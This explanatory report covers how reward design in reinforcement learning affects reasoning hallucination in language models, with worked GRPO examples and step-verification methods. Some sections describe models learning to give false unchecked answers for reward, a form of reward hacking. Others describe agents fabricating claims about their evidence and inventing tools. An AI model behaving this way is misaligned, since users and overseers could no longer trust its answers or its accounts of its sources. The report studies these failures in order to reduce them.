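# Training language models with verified-step rewards and causal learning to reduce reasoning hallucination

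## What is reasoning hallucination, and how can a reward for verified work train a model?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A *reasoning hallucination* is a step that is false, that contradicts the supplied evidence or isn't supported by it, or that does not follow from earlier steps. Developers try to reduce such steps through training. A program checks the model's work and turns the result into a numerical reward, and the training procedure then makes highly rewarded text more likely. The effect of training depends heavily on which part of the work the program checks, and it usually checks only the final answer.

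What counts as a hallucination also depends on the task. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, defines it as generated content without support under the task's stated frame of reference. If the task is to answer from one document, a true statement from elsewhere is unsupported. In an open search for facts, a claim is not false just because no source was found, and the survey labels such a claim unknown.

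### How a chain of thought goes wrong

Suppose a model receives three short passages.

- Passage A: Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891.
- Passage B: The Vistula flows through Kraków and Warsaw.
- Passage C: The Seine flows through Paris.

The question is which river flows through the city where Curie grew up. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires joining two facts. A sound reasoning chain takes Warsaw from Passage A and the Vistula from Passage B.

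"Curie grew up in Kraków" would be a false step that contradicts Passage A. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is true, but it is an unsupported step because no passage backs it. A model might also write that Curie moved to Paris and that the Seine flows through Paris, and conclude that the answer is the Seine. The passages support both facts, but the inference is invalid because the question asks about where she grew up.

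The Kraków error is especially difficult for training because Kraków is also on the Vistula, so a model that puts Curie's childhood there still reaches the right answer.

Real models do this often. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected reasoning from ten models on four sets of questions that come with source passages. Human annotators judged 2,044 steps from 437 reasoning chains. A step passed if the passages directly supported every claim in it, or if it was a valid deduction from them. For one question, a model had to name the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. No passage gave the location of his club, IF Brommapojkarna. The model wrote that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The annotators failed the step because the fact about Bromma came from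 outside the passages.

Among chains with at least one failed step, 49.5 percent still reached the correct answer. Pham and colleagues chose these chains because automatic judges had disagreed about them, so the figure describes hard cases and may not hold for ordinary output.

To build a list of error types, the same researchers had a model write free-form criticisms of tens of thousands of reasoning steps, grouped the criticisms by similarity, and merged the groups by hand into eight categories.

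| Error type | What goes wrong | Example from GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | The step turns a logical or causal relation around | A group must unite to have influence; the step makes inability to unite the requirement |
| Wrong argument reading | The step mistakes what the passage claims | An alliance fought Napoleon; the step makes him a member of it |
| Rule violation | The step breaks a stated constraint | Berto does not go to Canada; the step sends him there |
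| Overreaching claim | The conclusion is stronger than the premises | "Almost all" advances in genetics raise dilemmas; the step has "every" |
| Groundedness violation | The step adds a claim that no passage supports | No passage gives the place where a film director died; the step supplies Rome |
| Contradiction | The step opposes an explicit statement | The French won at Borodino; the step gives the victory to the Russians |
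| Confusion | The step attaches a fact to the wrong thing | The step assigns a Dutch term for a type of college to Finland as well |
| Evidence neglect | The step reports information as missing when it is present | The passage dates a building; the step reports no date |

In logic questions from standardized exams, at least 98 percent of errors were of the first four types, which are failures of inference. In multi-hop questions, at least 97 percent were of the last four types, which involve mishandled evidence. A check that only compares claims with passages would therefore suit multi-hop questions much better. Other lists of error types differ slightly. For example, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes six classes, including calculation errors, which GRACE leaves out because its questions avoid complex arithmetic.

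Missing knowledge explains only some of the false steps in a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) used a reference model to locate the hallucinated step in responses with wrong answers. Where the step misstated a fact, the researchers asked the original model about that fact in a separate question. In nearly 70 percent of the hallucinated samples, the model answered this question correctly, despite having misstated the fact while reasoning.

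A wrong reasoning step can lead to errors on other questions even when the final answer is right. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions about news articles. The articles supported 67.4 percent of the model's final answers, but they supported every sentence in only 6 percent of its reasoning chains. Some of that gap comes from filler and transitional remarks. When the researchers counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer, the share of fully supported chains rose to 39.1 percent. They then took hallucinated steps from responses with correct answers and had another model write new questions about those steps. The small model went wrong on 59.5 percent of them. The researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time, so this figure is closer to a worst case than an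 average.

### True, supported and causally important

A reasoning step may be true, the supplied evidence may support it, and the model's answer may depend on it. These three properties are easy to confuse, but a step can have any two without the third.

- **Truth** fails alone when the source is wrong. If Passage A contained a misprint and put Curie's childhood in Poznań, a step that repeated the misprint would have support and could determine the answer, and it would still be false.
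- **Support** fails alone when the model fills a gap correctly. Without Passage A, a model might produce "Warsaw" from its training data and build its answer on that. The Stockholm airport case appears to be of this sort.
- **Causal importance** fails alone when the reasoning is decorative. Both steps of the sound chain might be true and supported, while the model would have answered "the Vistula" with no reasoning at all.

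Causal importance is the hardest of the three to judge because a reader cannot determine it from the text alone. Explaining how to test for it requires some terms from the study of cause and effect.

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. For example, rain makes people open umbrellas and also wets the pavement, so the graph has arrows from rain to umbrellas and from rain to wet pavement, but none between umbrellas and wet pavement. Someone watching the street would still find that open umbrellas predict wet pavement well.

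An *intervention* sets one variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. If everyone agrees to open an umbrella regardless of the weather, open umbrellas are no longer evidence of rain, and opening them doesn't make the pavement wet. In the usual notation, P(wet | umbrellas) is the chance of wet pavement when umbrellas happen to be open, which is high. P(wet | do(umbrellas)) is the chance when someone forces them open, which equals the ordinary chance of wet pavement.

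A *counterfactual* is a question about how a particular past occasion would have gone if something had been different. Yesterday it rained, the umbrellas were open and the pavement was wet. Would the pavement have been dry if everyone had left their umbrellas at home? To answer, we keep what yesterday's evidence establishes (it rained), change the umbrellas, and follow the arrows again, and we find that the pavement is still wet.

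A model's chain of thought may agree perfectly with its answer without causing it, because the question and the passages influence both. Finding out whether the reasoning affects the answer requires altering the chain, not just reading it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a chain short at successive points and force the model to answer early. If the answer is as likely after a few words as after the whole chain, the chain had little causal importance. They distinguish this from *sufficiency*, which is whether an outside reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. A chain can be easy to check without affecting the answer, or it can determine the answer but be too vague to check.

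Much of the literature uses "faithful" for two of these properties. A step is faithful to its context if the sources back it, and reasoning is faithful to the model's process if it reflects what actually determined the answer. Pham and colleagues point out that a step can have either kind of faithfulness without the other. From here on, this report uses *supported* for the first meaning and *causally important* for the second. The second term is slightly narrower than the original, since an explanation may influence an answer and still omit other things that influenced it.

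### From imitation to reward

The simplest way to teach a model to reason in writing is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it to imitate example texts. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token in a worked solution more probable given the text before it, by minimizing the average of −log p(token | preceding text).

If the examples contain only supported steps, the model learns to produce text that resembles supported reasoning. But during training it only continues text that someone else wrote. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) note in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that the model, when in use, has to continue from its own tokens, including its own mistakes.

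In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Researchers call the model a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is choosing the next token from a vocabulary that often has more than 50,000 tokens.

The score comes from a *verifier*, a program or model that checks an answer or a step and returns a verdict. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *step reward* depends on verdicts about individual steps. The Kraków response earns full marks under an outcome reward but loses some under a step reward if the verifier detects the contradiction with Passage A.

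*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Earlier systems commonly took their reward from a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with an automatic check. For grade-school math problems, the Tulu 3 check extracted the final number from the response and compared it with the known answer. A response earned 10 points if the two matched and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning that led to the number.

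An outcome reward of this kind is popular largely because it takes little compute and is hard to dispute. It also doesn't require defining what good reasoning looks like. A step reward requires a verifier that can judge a sentence of reasoning, which outside mathematics and code depends more on understanding meaning than on calculation.

### One update, worked through

RLVR determines where the reward comes from, but a separate algorithm has to use the rewards to update the model. Tulu 3 used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources. It drops the second network and compares each response with other responses to the same question.

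An update begins with sampling. The policy writes a group of responses to one question (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, eight in the example below). The verifier gives each response a reward, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes each response's *advantage*, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

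$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses. Suppose two of the eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation for rewards of 0 and 1 as √(share correct × share incorrect), which here is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 are equal apart from rounding.

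The eight responses to the Curie question might look like this.

| Response | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curie grew up in Warsaw; the Vistula flows through Warsaw | Vistula | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Curie grew up in Kraków; the Vistula flows through Kraków | Vistula | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Curie grew up in Warsaw; she moved to Paris; the Seine flows through Paris | Seine | 0 | −0.58 |
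| 4 to 8 | Other errors, with neither Warsaw nor Kraków as her home | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 |

The last step is to update the model. The advantage multiplies the adjustment to every token in the response. A positive advantage makes each token more likely in its context, and a negative one makes it less likely. Two restraints keep the change small. The first compares the token's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive for further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band. With a typical setting of 0.2, this happens to a token in a correct response once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. The second is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

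The fabricated step in response 2 thus receives +1.73, the same as the sound steps in response 1. The true statement that Curie grew up in Warsaw receives −0.58 in response 3 because a later inference went wrong. If all these responses open with the same words, and we ignore differences in response length, we can add up the contributions at the point where the city appears. The total is 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15 for "Warsaw" and +1.73 for "Kraków", so in this group the update pushes the model harder toward the false city than toward the true one.

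Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO's uniform credit follows from its design. When the only reward arrives at the end, the total reward still to come is the same at every position in the response. The group average is also the same at every position, so the difference between them cannot vary from token to token. The reward therefore shows which responses were better, but not which steps made them better.

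Outcome rewards can still reduce bad reasoning. Over many groups, a step that usually leads to wrong answers gets more negative advantages than positive ones, so the model writes it less often. After GRPO training, Shao and colleagues' model improved from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on grade-school problems and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on a harder set of competition problems. But outcome rewards don't correct errors that leave the final answer unchanged. Kraków and Warsaw lie on the same river, so the model would not learn to prefer the correct city however many times it sampled this question. Li and Ng (2025) argue in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that outcome rewards actually increase hallucination, but whether they do is a question for experiments.

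If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Rare successes count for more. A single correct response in eight would get an advantage of +2.65, while each of seven correct responses would get only +0.38. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the division by the standard deviation because it gives questions of different difficulty different weights. It also criticizes GRPO for dividing each response's contribution by its length, which gives a long wrong response a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. This may partly explain why chains of thought grow longer during training.

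A step reward can be used in this procedure in two ways. The simpler is to add it to the response's total reward. Pham and colleagues add the fraction of supported steps to the score for the answer, so response 1 would now score higher than response 2. But every token in response 2, including the fabricated city, would still have the same advantage. The other way is to give different tokens different advantages. In the step-level version of GRPO in DeepSeekMath, a trained model scores each step, the algorithm normalizes those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. The advantage of a token in the first step therefore depends on the scores of the whole chain, so a false first step can still get a positive advantage if several well-scored steps follow it.

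## Does rewarding only the final answer make models hallucinate more?

It can, but the effect depends on the task. After training on outcome rewards, some models called nonexistent tools and answered unanswerable questions more often than before. In competition mathematics, similar training made correct answers more likely to rest on correct reasoning. Li and Ng make the broadest claim of harm, concluding that reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning significantly increases hallucination, but their evidence doesn't isolate the reward as the cause.

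### A comparison of twelve models

Li and Ng, whose paper also appeared as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, paired six ordinary models with six reasoning models and ran all twelve on three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and a separate model judges whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA works the same way with 450 questions in Chinese. In HaluEval, the model has to pick the correct answer to each question from two candidates.

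The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three tests. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs, so lower numbers mean more hallucination. V3 and R1 are large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last row compares two OpenAI models that were not among the twelve but appear in the same paper.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Reasoning training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
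|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Supervised fine-tuning and RL | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | Includes RL | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

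To find out why R1 did worse than V3, Li and Ng examined by hand R1's responses to 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. The most common cause was an error in the intermediate reasoning, followed by a wrong final answer after correct reasoning. In other cases, R1 wrote reasoning that could have led to the right answer, then kept going and reached a wrong one. The remaining failures included unfinished responses. Li and Ng suspect the outcome reward is responsible because it ignores intermediate steps. But they chose only questions on which R1 did worse and report no matching check of V3's errors, so the sample describes R1's failures without showing that the reward caused them.

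A larger problem is that four of the six reasoning models had no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek distilled them through supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples generated with R1. These models show the steepest drops in the table. They may have inherited behaviors that R1 learned through reinforcement learning, but the imitation itself could also have caused the drops.

Some of the scores are also too low for ignorance to explain. On the HaluEval questions, where random guessing between the two candidates would give 50 percent, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6 percent and the ordinary 7B model scored 38.4 percent. If R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had made a real choice every time, reversing its choices would have scored 88.4 percent, higher than any model in the paper. A strong pull toward wrong candidates could produce such a low score, but so could responses that broke off early or contained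 no usable choice. The prompt required the final answer to be between special tags, and a model can fail to do this even when it knows the answer.

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with RL, scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests. The two models may differ in ways other than RL training, but V3 and R1 also do.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares how many factual questions distilled and RL-trained models left unanswered. At 14 billion parameters, an ordinary Qwen model left 1,136 unanswered, a distilled one 102, and an RL-trained one 103. Their accuracy on the questions all three attempted was 12.5, 10.5 and 10.0 percent, respectively. At 32 billion parameters, the unanswered counts were 2,492, 76 and 63, in the same order, and accuracy hardly differed. Distillation alone was therefore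 enough to make models abstain far less.

Other tests reverse the result for the two DeepSeek models. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on factual questions without source passages. R1 scored higher than V3 on both question sets, with 28.5 versus 23.8 percent on SimpleQA and 79.0 versus 76.8 percent on TriviaQA. Three other models trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL also gained 0.6 to 4.0 points. All five distilled models lost accuracy on average. Among three models trained with RL alone, five of the six scores fell, and one model dropped from 45.4 to 15.5 percent on TriviaQA.

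Yao and colleagues compared released models and trained none themselves, so differences in data and settings may account for part of this pattern. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a false answer from a missing one. One RL-only model, for example, kept repeating an invented line of television dialogue and never gave an answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of the full pipeline, with both kinds of training, as still under debate.

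### Three theorems about outcome rewards

Li and Ng also offer a mathematical explanation. Their three theorems assume a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, with *p* as the model's chance of answering correctly.

One theorem concerns the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters. A correct response produces some gradient $g^*$, and a wrong one produces zero. The average gradient is then $p\,g^*$, and its variance is $p(1-p)\|g^*\|^2$. The theorem states that this variance is extremely high when *p* is small. In fact $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, and shrinks to 0.0099 when *p* is 0.01. What grows is the variance relative to the squared average:

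$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\|g^*\|^2}{p^2\,\|g^*\|^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This ratio is 1 at *p* = 0.5 and 99 at *p* = 0.01. The closing lines of the proof state the relative version of the claim, which is correct. A model that rarely succeeds will learn slowly and erratically. With GRPO and groups of eight, for example, about 92 percent of groups at *p* = 0.01 would contain no correct response, and the model would learn nothing from them. But the average update still points toward the correct answer, so the noise doesn't explain why a model would fabricate more.

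According to another theorem, training forces the model to keep its *entropy* high, meaning that it spreads probability widely over possible outputs. Li and Ng argue that a wider spread brings more hallucination. Their proof assumes that the model must keep at least a small probability on every output it hasn't tried, because otherwise it might never find the right one. High entropy follows from this assumption, but the reward doesn't require it, since a policy that always writes the same correct response earns the maximum reward with zero entropy. Tu and colleagues note that RL often sharpens a model's output distribution, which is the opposite of what the theorem suggests.

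The remaining theorem is sound. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, every reward is zero, the gradient is zero, and training cannot correct the error. This explains why outcome rewards may leave a confident mistake in place, but it doesn't explain new mistakes, since a reward of zero never pushed the model toward that answer. The theorem also supports checking individual steps, as Li and Ng's training method, FSPO, does, because a step reward can still give such a model something to learn from.

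None of the three theorems covers the Kraków case, where a false step gains a positive advantage because the final answer happens to be right.

### Invented tools and unanswerable questions

Training the same model in several ways gives better evidence than comparing finished products. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which can call external tools such as a calculator. They wrote requests that each required a particular tool, drawn from a set of 296, then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. A judge model counted a response as hallucinated if it invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

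They then trained the model with GRPO on tool-use tasks in two versions, which differed only in whether the model had to reason in writing before calling a tool.

| Training | Hallucinated, no tool available (%) | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| RL without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| RL with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

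Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning, since RL without reasoning had a modest effect. But the model that reasoned also learned the tool-use tasks much better, so it may have hallucinated more either because it reasoned or because it learned more from training that rewarded using tools.

Two further experiments favor the first explanation. When the researchers trained the model only on grade-school math problems, without tools, it still invented and misused tools more often as training went on. They also tested Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the training. With no tool available, switching it on raised the hallucination rate from 4.1 to 5.4 percent in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1 to 8.8 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one. These increases are much smaller than the jump to 90.2 percent. With an irrelevant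 tool, the smaller model's rate rose more, from 36.2 to 56.8 percent. In that test, the paper's prompt for reasoning models includes an instruction to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged misuse.

The damage was hard to undo. Explicitly telling the model to use only tools provided in the prompt lowered the hallucination rate only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 55.8 percent, but the reward on tool-use tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two remedies, neither of which rewarded individual steps.

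Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar loss of restraint in mathematics. They made competition problems unanswerable by removing or blurring necessary information. In one original problem, consecutive positive integers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard, one is erased, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so it has no single answer. A model trained with ordinary outcome rewards assumed that there were 18 integers and derived the answer 37. Its algebra was correct, but nothing in the problem supported the assumption.

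The researchers trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 solvable problems. An instruction added to each question allowed the model to reply "I don't know," but all four models abstained less often on unanswerable questions after training. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30 percent to 8 percent. Abstaining could never earn a reward during training because every problem had an answer.

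Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave full reward for answering "I don't know" to those. The same model now abstained on 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent on grade-school math and from 57 to 50 percent on a set of competition problems. The smallest model barely changed with 10 percent unanswerable problems, abstaining on 4 percent of the word problems, and needed at least 30 percent.

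This remedy still rewarded only the final answer, so the original harm came largely from a training set in which abstaining was never correct. It is less clear how well the remedy works outside mathematics. On factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate rose from 9 to 99 percent. But every test with answerable questions was mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have looked just as good.

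### When an unchecked answer pays better

Outcome rewards can also favor false answers when the verifier can check only some answers. In an experiment from *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), models had to decide whether a short Python function was correct. They could answer "buggy" and supply an input that makes the function fail, which a program can confirm, or answer "correct," which tests cannot prove. The experiment rewarded the answer "correct" without any check, even on buggy functions, to imitate bugs that tests miss.

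Let *b* be the reward for answering "correct," *r* the reward for a valid failing input, and *p* the share of the model's proposed inputs that are valid. On a buggy function, the false answer "correct" always receives *b*, while "buggy" receives *pr* on average. The simplest prediction is that GRPO teaches the model to report bugs when *pr/b* is above 1 and to falsely answer "correct" when it is below 1. One of the models started with *p* = 0.735. If both rewards were one point, the ratio would be 0.735, and the model would receive more reward on average for the false answer.

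Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven setups, which also included logic puzzles and grade-school math. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, where collapse means that the model gave the honest kind of answer on at most 20 percent of the relevant questions. With a ratio slightly below 1, a model could still recover if its checkable answers improved quickly enough during training. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs recovered to honest-answer rates between 68 and 85 percent. When the researchers replaced the check with random rewards of the same initial average value, so that better answers no longer brought a higher reward, all four runs collapsed.

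A very high reward for answering "buggy" caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two code models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy.

The models that collapsed may still have encoded the right answers. On one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still identify the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had stopped giving it. When the researchers rewarded only answers with valid proofs, the models stayed 90 to 99.5 percent honest throughout. These experiments show that a gap in the verifier can lead to collapse, but the researchers built the gap in on purpose and don't estimate how common such gaps are.

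### Sounder reasoning in mathematics

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a more favorable conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They begin with Pass@K, a common measure of the chance that at least one of *K* sampled responses has the correct answer. Earlier work had found that a base model, before any RL, often catches up with its RL-trained version when *K* is large. This suggested that RL only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

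Wen and colleagues object that base models often reach correct answers through bad reasoning. In one of their examples, a base model had to find a bound on the squared length of a rhombus's diagonal. It wrongly treated the rhombus as a square and still got the correct answer, 480.

Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If *D* of *G* sampled responses meet both conditions, then

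$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Ordinary Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of correct answers in place of *D*. Among the eight responses to the Curie question, two had the correct answer, and one of those had correct reasoning. With *K* = 4, Pass@K is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79 and CoT-Pass@K is 1 − 35/70 = 0.50.

The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on math problems with a variant of GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought three times. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K as *K* grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every *K* up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the stronger evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent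 on two easier sets, which the base model could already solve within a few attempts. It was absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers.

In a separate training run, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the start and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

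Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favors correct reasoning on average, provided that it leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Call these two chances α and β, let $p_c$ be the share of chains with correct reasoning, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of an incorrect chain approaches

$$-\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

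which is negative whenever α is greater than β. In the Curie example, one chain in eight is correct and reaches the right answer, while one of the seven incorrect chains does too. The average advantage of the incorrect chains is therefore −(1/8)(6/7)/0.433 ≈ −0.25. The Kraków response still gets +1.73, since the theorem concerns only the average. If Kraków were the only mistake the model made, α and β would be equal and the theorem would not apply. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce incorrect reasoning when their condition fails.

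Their measurements depend on the judge model. The researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but the judge may make the same mistake in all three of its verdicts. A correct chain may also have little causal effect on the answer, and Tu and colleagues treat CoT-Pass@K as describing a model's behavior, not explaining it.

The improvement also did not extend to factual recall. Yao and colleagues tested the same two models and found that DAPO-Qwen-32B scored below its base model on both SimpleQA (5.9 versus 9.7 percent) and TriviaQA (58.5 versus 64.1 percent). Its training problems were all mathematical, with whole-number answers. A bad step in such a problem will often produce the wrong number and lose the reward, but the training gave the model little practice in recalling facts and no reward for admitting that it didn't know one.

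## How can a single reasoning step be checked?

Every step verifier passes some false steps, which training then reinforces, and fails some true ones, which training then discourages. The harm from these mistakes depends partly on how often the model writes false steps.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 steps, 20 percent of which are false, and a verifier passes 10 percent of false steps and 95 percent of true ones. The verifier will pass 20 of the 200 false steps and 760 of the 800 true ones, so 20 of the 780 rewarded steps, or about 2.6 percent, are false. It will also fail 180 false steps and 40 true ones, so about 18 percent of the steps it fails are true. With a weaker model that gets 80 percent of its steps wrong, about 30 percent of the steps rewarded using the same verifier would be false.

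Small error rates add up over a long chain. If the verifier passes 95 percent of true steps and its mistakes are independent, a chain of ten true steps has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent chance of passing at every step, so requiring every step to pass would reject about 40 percent of flawless chains. The error rates also change during training, because training favors whatever passes. If the model drifts toward false steps that the verifier passes half the time, the share of passed steps that are false in the first example rises from 2.6 to 11.6 percent.

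### Comparing the step with the evidence

The most direct test of support is *entailment*, meaning that anyone who accepts the source text must also accept the step. A typical classifier labels the pair of texts "entailment," "contradiction" or "neutral," where neutral means that the source neither entails nor contradicts the step. HHEM-2.1, a small hallucination detector from the company Vectara, instead returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well a source supports a claim. Models of this size need little enough compute to run on every sentence of every sampled response. Li and Ng's FSPO computes its step rewards by comparing steps with evidence.

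Small models vary widely in accuracy. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* tested two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on SNLI, a standard collection of labeled sentence pairs. The instruction-tuned version labeled 90.8 percent of the pairs correctly, and the base version labeled 54.5 percent correctly. Most of the base version's errors came from wrongly answering "neutral." When it answered "entailment" or "contradiction," it was right about 95 percent of the time.

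Entailment checks miss bad inferences from correct facts, so they would pass every step in the Curie response that ended with the Seine. They also pass steps that repeat a misprint in the source, and any sentence copied from a passage, even if it is useless.

A related check is to trace where a claim came from. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) applies this to search agents, models that query a search engine and reason over the results. An earlier agent, Search-R1, was asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. None of the three documents it retrieved named the place, but it wrote that it knew from the search results that the answer was Paris. Paris is correct, so an outcome reward would give the response full credit even though the search results didn't support it. Huang and colleagues call such false attribution "evidence fabrication".

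SOAR separates the two possible sources of an answer. For each query, the search engine returns documents, and the model lists information from its memory, given only the query and not its earlier reasoning. Both lists go into the agent's context, labeled "external" and "internal." Before answering, the agent states which one it used, and a program checks by exact match whether the answer agrees with that source. A match adds 0.1 to the reward, compared with 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format.

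The table shows how often a judge model, GPT-5.6-Sol, found fabrication in the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter agent.

| Training | All answers (%) | Correct answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08 | 7.57 | 24.14 |
| SOAR without the source reward | 6.75 | 2.75 | 10.79 |
| SOAR | 4.05 | 1.34 | 6.92 |

The overall rate fell by 12.0 percentage points, or 74.8 percent. Separating the sources accounts for 9.3 of those points and the reward for 2.7, although Huang and colleagues call the reward the primary driver of the improvement.

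Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 197 of 200 sampled decisions, so the judge seems to have applied its criterion reliably. The criterion itself is more doubtful, because it counts reasoning as grounded if the reasoning depends on information given to the agent, and under SOAR that information includes the model's own recollections. Unless the researchers removed these recollections before judging, the judge could count the same false memory as fabrication in Search-R1's reasoning and as evidence in SOAR's.

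The exact-match check takes almost no compute, and replacing it with a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, raised average answer accuracy only from 41.6 to 41.9 percent. However, the exact-match check tests only the final answer, not the steps. An agent that wrongly answered "Seine" and declared an external source could still receive the 0.1 reward, because "Seine" appears in Passage C.

### Translating the step into logic

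A formal checker works on formulas instead of sentences. The solver Z3, for example, looks for values that make every formula in a set true. To check a step, a program gives Z3 the premises and the negation of the step. If no values satisfy them all, the step follows from the premises.

Suppose Ana, Berto and Carla are in a puzzle where each visits a different country out of Canada, Japan and Peru. Berto does not go to Canada, and Ana goes to Peru. The step "Berto goes to Japan" is valid because, if it were false, he would have to go to Canada or Peru, and the clues rule out both.

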